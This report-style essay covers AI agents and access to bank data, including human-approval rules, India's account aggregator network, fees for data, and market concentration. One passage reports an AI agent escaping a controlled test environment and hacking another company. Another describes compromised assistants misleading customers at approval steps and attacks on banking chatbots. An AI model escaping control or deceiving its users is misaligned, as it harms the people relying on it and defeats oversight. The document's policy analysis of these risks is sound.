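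Logs help victims find out what happened in an attack, though they don't stop it. The Drift hackers deleted traces of their searches, but the logs survived, and companies could use them to look for stolen data. Britain's data protection regulator requires traceable logs and meaningful human involvement when agents use personal data, according to the DRCF. But detailed logs create another copy of the data to protect. A log of which accounts an agent read, and when, would be safer to keep than a log of the transactions themselves.

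Regulators emphasize human approval. In its final guidance on 15 October 2026, the FSB said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a suggestion from its June draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Policymakers had particular reason to worry after an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent did this without an outsider taking it over, so safeguards against hostile text would not have been enough.

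The best argument against relying on people is also in the June draft, where the FSB accepted that humans cannot practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. Triggers partly solve this by showing a person only the risky decisions. But an attacker can exploit a reviewer who has grown used to approving harmless requests, a danger Stephen T calls oversight fatigue. The approval request also has to appear somewhere the agent can't alter, such as the bank's own screen. If a compromised assistant describes the request to the customer and passes on her answer, she may approve something quite different from what she was told.

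Fixed limits enforced by ordinary software don't depend on anyone's attention. Stephen T would place spending caps and lists of permitted recipients outside the model, so that a manipulated agent could not exceed them. JPMorganChase, in its own response to the FSB, listed similar controls, including access only to what a task requires, limits enforced while the agent runs, and circuit breakers. The best evidence is still Lee and Lee's small test, in which software withheld sensitive fields that a rule in the prompt failed to protect. But the software missed sensitive values outside the named fields, so such limits protect only what someone has specified.

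Corporate Compliance Insights reports that automated attacks on banking chatbots succeeded between 1 and more than 64 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Even 1 per cent is high for a system that strangers can reach repeatedly, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, since real attempts are not independent and a bank may notice the failures. The test covered chatbots rather than agents connected to accounts, so it is weak evidence about the data-sharing systems themselves.

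The FSB's guidance is not binding, and its June draft dealt mainly with agents that financial companies deploy. Stephen T objected that banks will also face agents working for their customers, and asked the FSB to cover them. A bank can check such an agent's token, limit the data it sends to the agent and refuse payments, but it cannot separate the agent's memory from its email connection or remove the agent's other tools. The customer makes those choices when she sets up the assistant, and she is probably the person least able to judge the risks.

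## Who controls access to the data

Even a carefully chosen assistant may be unable to read a customer's bank account. Her bank may charge too much for the data, or the intermediary may not connect to that bank. The company that runs the assistant may not serve her country, or the body that certifies participants may have rejected it. Each of these organisations has more power over her, and over the others, when there are few alternatives to it.

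### Seventeen Account Aggregators, five with most of the business

Banks and lenders make much of a borrower's choice among India's roughly 17 account aggregators (AAs). Venkatesh Krishnamoorti, who runs an AA called Saafe, says that institutions usually connect to only four or five AAs and that the business has stayed with the top five, according to Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026). This is one executive's account, and Saafe would gain if the business spread more widely.

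The number of data providers connected to each AA fits his description. HyperVerge's *Pick the Right Account Aggregator*, a vendor's guide for lenders, put Anumati first in early 2026, with more than 80. CAMS had more than 70, OneMoney more than 65, and Finvu and NADL more than 60 each, while four AAs had none. These figures don't measure market share, since an AA connected to 60 large banks could carry more data than one connected to 80 small ones. But even Anumati could not reach a large part of the network, which had about 176 providers.

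B G Mahesh, Sahamati's chief executive, attributes the pattern to the technical and legal work a bank had to do for each new AA, which kept large banks from connecting to all of them. On the October 2026 figures, linking all 177 providers and 1,212 users to all 16 AAs would have taken 22,224 separate connections. Borrowers whose AA did not work with their lender often dropped out of the application.

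On 7 October 2026 the central bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced that AAs would become interoperable, so that a customer could reach all her accounts through any one of them. The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026) reports that he presented this as a cure for fragmentation. The deadline was 31 December, but in late November ReBIT brought it forward to 1 December, the day a new fee system began. A source told Kawale that some AAs had asked for the change because a gap between the two dates could have favoured larger players. Mahesh said the two measures were not linked.

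The network is unlikely to have finished the work by that day. Nikhil Kurhe of Finarkein, a company helping to implement the change, described a push for a "version zero" and expected some of the larger banks to need longer.

Once AAs can connect to one another, each institution needs to connect to only one. That takes 1,389 connections plus 120 between AAs, about a fifteenth of the earlier number. A small AA should benefit, because lenders can no longer shut out its customers. But a lender that once needed five AAs to reach its borrowers now needs one, and it may pick the biggest. Much depends on whether the lender or the borrower chooses, and a borrower who first encounters an AA inside her lender's app will probably accept the one shown there.

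Changing AAs later may also be awkward. According to Sahamati's *FAQ*, the network's participation terms gave customers the right to download their consents from one AA and upload them to another, but nobody had worked out the technical details. Sahamati has since stopped accepting signatories to those terms.

### A published price for each fetch

Banks used to bear the cost of sending data through the network. Since 1 December 2026 they have earned a fee for it, under a system that Sahamati had postponed by a month after requests from participants (Business Standard, *Account aggregator network's new pricing model rollout postponed by a month*, 2026).

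The lender pays for each successful fetch from an account. Its account aggregator sends it one bill, keeps a share of the payment and passes the rest to the bank and to Sahamati. The bank gets its share only if it meets the minimum success rate for the month. Nobody in the network may charge the customer directly, though lenders could recover the cost by charging more for loans. So far the fees apply only to deposit accounts, including those of sole proprietors.

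All participating lenders can get the same published terms, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026). Large lenders could previously negotiate their own deals, so this removes one advantage of size. The fee also gives an agent's operator a reason not to fetch data from the same account repeatedly.

The technology service providers, which connect lenders and banks to the AAs, get no share of the fee. The founder of one provider told Kawale that AAs with their own technology arms could now give that technology to lenders for free. If so, a fee meant to support the whole network could strengthen the AAs that already do the most.

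Sahamati's position has also changed. Its September 2025 presentation, *Account Aggregator ecosystem Overview*, lists a central registry with more than 600 entries, a token service, a certification framework and more than 300 certified entities. Sahamati also writes the code that limits how often lenders may fetch data, and it now earns money when they do. The central bank recognises Sahamati as the network's self-regulatory organisation, which is some check on it. But representatives of the data users, data providers and AAs worked out the fee, which those same parties pay or receive.

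In India, a company regulated by the central bank that joins the network to receive data must also supply any data of the specified kinds that it holds. This prevents a bank from collecting its rivals' records through the network while withholding its own.

### Two kinds of consent manager

India's data protection rules, published in November 2025, create a second type of go-between, the consent manager. It registers with the Data Protection Board and lets people give, review and withdraw consent for any kind of personal data. Registration was due to open a year after publication. A consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. It must avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that use the data and be unable to read the data that passes through it.

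That description would fit an AA almost exactly. The rules illustrate the role with a bank that asks a customer, through a consent manager, for her statement from another bank. A lender in the AA network makes the same kind of request. But an AA can deliver data only to companies overseen by a financial regulator, whereas a consent manager can serve any organisation that joins its platform, potentially including an AI company.

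The rules don't mention AAs, so it is unclear whether an AA must register twice and which regulator prevails if the two disagree. Established AAs could use a second registration to expand into health or telecoms records. If new companies enter instead, a borrower would have one dashboard for her bank consents and another for everything else. Either way, a general-purpose assistant would need the borrower's bank to join the platform.

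### What American banks may charge

In the United States, the dispute is over how much power the data holder should have. The 2024 federal rule would bar banks from charging for access, but it is on hold. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that JPMorganChase, the country's largest bank, had sent aggregators price lists for customer data they had been getting for free. Forbes estimated that the fees could cost Plaid, one of the aggregators, $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue.

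JPMorganChase's argument was about cost. According to an internal memo that CNBC reported that month, aggregators sent the bank's systems 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers initiated only 13 per cent of them. Banks say that they pay to build and secure the interfaces, while aggregators sell access to the data and contribute nothing. India's fee system is partly consistent with this argument, since banks there are paid for delivering data.

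Plaid replied that every connection starts with a customer's permission, and that data requests made when customers aren't using an app still benefit them, for example by letting the app warn them of an overdraft or a suspicious payment. Fintech trade groups called the fees a charge on people's own data, which a bank could set high enough to cripple competing apps. Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, had supported the 2024 rule and its ban on fees.

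The 13 per cent figure is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because an overdraft alert is most useful when the customer isn't checking her account. The banks' worry about volume is better founded for AI agents. An agent that fetches data every five minutes makes 8,640 requests in a 30-day month, so about 220,000 customers with such agents would generate as much traffic as all the aggregators together sent JPMorganChase that June. A modest fee per request would discourage such frequent fetching, but it is hard to tell a modest fee from one designed to keep competitors out.

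Outsiders can't judge the fees JPMorganChase charges. On 16 September 2025 the bank and Plaid announced a renewed agreement that included a pricing structure, but they did not publish the prices. CNBC reported that by mid-November the bank had paid agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95 per cent of the data requests it received, at lower prices than it first proposed.

| | India's AA network | JPMorganChase's agreements |
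|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The lender or other data user | The aggregator, which may pass the cost to apps |
| Who receives the money | The bank, the AA and Sahamati | The bank |
| Price | Published | Private |
| Service standard | The bank loses its fee below a minimum success rate | Whatever the contract requires |

A new aggregator in India can look up what its customers will pay. In the United States, it would have to negotiate with the bank without knowing what Plaid pays. JPMorganChase and ten other large banks are also among the owners of Akoya, an intermediary that wants the federal government to ban scraping. The CFPB's pending rewrite of the rule could settle whether banks may charge for access.

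### Assistants as the place where people see their money

If a user can ask one assistant about every account she has, she may stop opening her bank's app. The assistant's operator would then influence which savings account she hears about and which lender she applies to. Many people already ask OpenAI's assistant about money, and the company's planned work with Intuit would let them apply for a credit card.

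There is still little evidence that a few AI companies will control access to the data. Perplexity's similar service suggests that the bank connection is easy to copy, and a user could try a second assistant in a few minutes by approving another connection.

A user who switches assistants would find it harder to move facts she had told the first one herself, such as a debt to her parents, because no bank can give them to the new one. These user-asserted facts may therefore tie her to an assistant more firmly than verified facts do.

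Plaid is currently a stronger candidate for control because OpenAI and Perplexity both depend on it. The US Justice Department sued in November 2020 to stop the card network Visa from buying Plaid for $5.3 billion, arguing that the deal would remove a future competitor in payments. The companies abandoned the deal two months later. The case kept Plaid independent of Visa but did not create an alternative to Plaid. An assistant could switch to another aggregator, though its users might have to reconnect their banks.

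India has regulated services that do some of the same work. By June 2026 nearly 60 million people used personal finance apps that get data through account aggregators, according to IANS. Business Standard's *Your financial life, one statement* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 people with electronic share accounts will also see their bank deposits in the consolidated statement they already receive for their investments. Malhotra said this could help families find deposits after an account holder's death. People can't ask a statement questions, but it lets them see their deposits and investments together without giving the data to an AI company.

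Competition authorities have so far paid more attention to AI assistants that cannot get access than to those that control it. Two European Commission cases are examples, though neither concerns bank data. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own assistant uses. In February it told Meta of its preliminary view that the company had broken competition law by shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

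The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that EU lawmakers were moving to keep the largest technology platforms out of the data-sharing system in a proposed law on financial data. Such a ban would stop Google from combining people's bank records with the other data it holds about them. It would also exclude some of the few companies with the resources to compete with OpenAI.

### When a shared system fails

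India's payment system, UPI, failed for several hours on 12 April 2025. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs it, traced the failure to banks' software overloading the system with checks on whether earlier payments had gone through. From August the corporation limited each customer to 50 balance checks a day in any one app. Agents that monitor accounts would produce the same kind of traffic, and a limit like this would affect useful agents as much as badly written ones.

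The AA network doesn't send all its data through one channel, so one AA could fail while others kept working. But until interoperability is widespread, customers of the failed AA can't simply switch to another. The whole network shares Sahamati's registry and token service, so a failure there could affect far more people.

Competing companies may also rely on the same supplier without their customers knowing. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025, Perplexity, the brokerage app Robinhood and the payment app Venmo all had problems. A user's backup app might have been down too. This was a cloud failure, so it is only indirect evidence of what an outage at Plaid would do.

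### People whose records don't fit

Business Standard's editorial *Seamless credit network* (2026) argues that interoperability can make lending more inclusive. Interoperability should help borrowers who have the records a lender needs but use an account aggregator (AA) that can't deliver them, though it won't help people whose accounts the network cannot find.

All the banks that supply data share savings accounts held by one person, but only some share the current accounts of sole proprietors, according to Sahamati's *account types activated on aas*. A woman whose only savings are in a joint account with her husband may therefore have a long banking history but no records she can share with a lender's agent. Customers also can't use AAs to find NRE and NRO accounts, which are for Indians living abroad, according to Sahamati's status page. The requirement that mobile numbers match is a further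 obstacle for people who share a phone.

Other people have few records of any kind. The World Bank's 2025 Global Findex survey found that 89 per cent of Indian adults had an account, but 16 per cent had one they did not use. In the United States, the federal deposit insurer found that 4.2 per cent of households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account in 2023. An agent can still ask these people about their income, but if lenders come to expect verified facts, they will give even true answers less weight than they do now.

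### What governments can obtain

A government can't get a person's transactions from an account aggregator (AA) because the AA can't read them, but the AA's record of requests could reveal that someone has applied for five loans in a month. Consent managers will have similar records for other kinds of data, and the 2025 rules require them to keep those records for at least seven years. India's data protection law also lets the government exempt state agencies from its provisions on grounds such as security and public order.

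A government can request a customer's records directly from her bank, whether or not she has shared them elsewhere. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that limits how federal agencies obtain those records. Sharing lets a government also request data from others, including the aggregator and the company behind the assistant. The assistant's copy may include the customer's explanations of her spending.

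Courts can also override deletion promises. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by news publishers. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. ChatGPT could not connect to bank accounts at the time, but a similar order today could cover chats in which users discuss their balances, regardless of OpenAI's 30-day deletion policy for synced data.

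### Whether any remedy has spread control

India's interoperability rule is only days old, so the best evidence of its likely effect comes from UPI, which has let customers of different banks and apps pay one another since 2016. Customers can choose freely among UPI apps, yet PhonePe and Google Pay have handled about four in five payments in recent years. The payments corporation announced a 30 per cent cap on any app's share in 2020, but in late 2024 it moved the deadline for compliance to the end of 2026. The AA market might become less concentrated because customers care less about which AA they use, but that indifference could just as easily favour whichever AA the lender lists first.

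Britain's experience is more encouraging. After a competition inquiry, its authorities required the largest banks to give authorised companies free access to their data. The FCA later found that large banks' share of personal current accounts fell from 68 per cent in 2018 to 64 per cent in 2021, while digital challengers' share rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Open banking may have helped, but the challengers also had better apps and no branches to pay for, so the figures don't isolate its effect. Babina and colleagues found that investment in fintech companies rose after countries adopted open banking policies, which is better evidence that access to data attracts new competitors. Their finding doesn't show that those competitors stay independent or that the number of intermediaries between them and the banks grows.

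Fee rules have an even shorter track record. India's took effect on 1 December. In the United States, private contracts have so far set the fees, and they most likely favour aggregators large enough to bargain with JPMorganChase. A published price that every aggregator paid would remove that advantage, but only if a regulator kept it close to the cost of delivering the data.

Credentials held by the user could in theory weaken all four kinds of control, but Europe has too few working wallets for any effect on competition to be visible. Wallets would also create new points of control, because someone has to approve the issuers and decide which wallet apps qualify.
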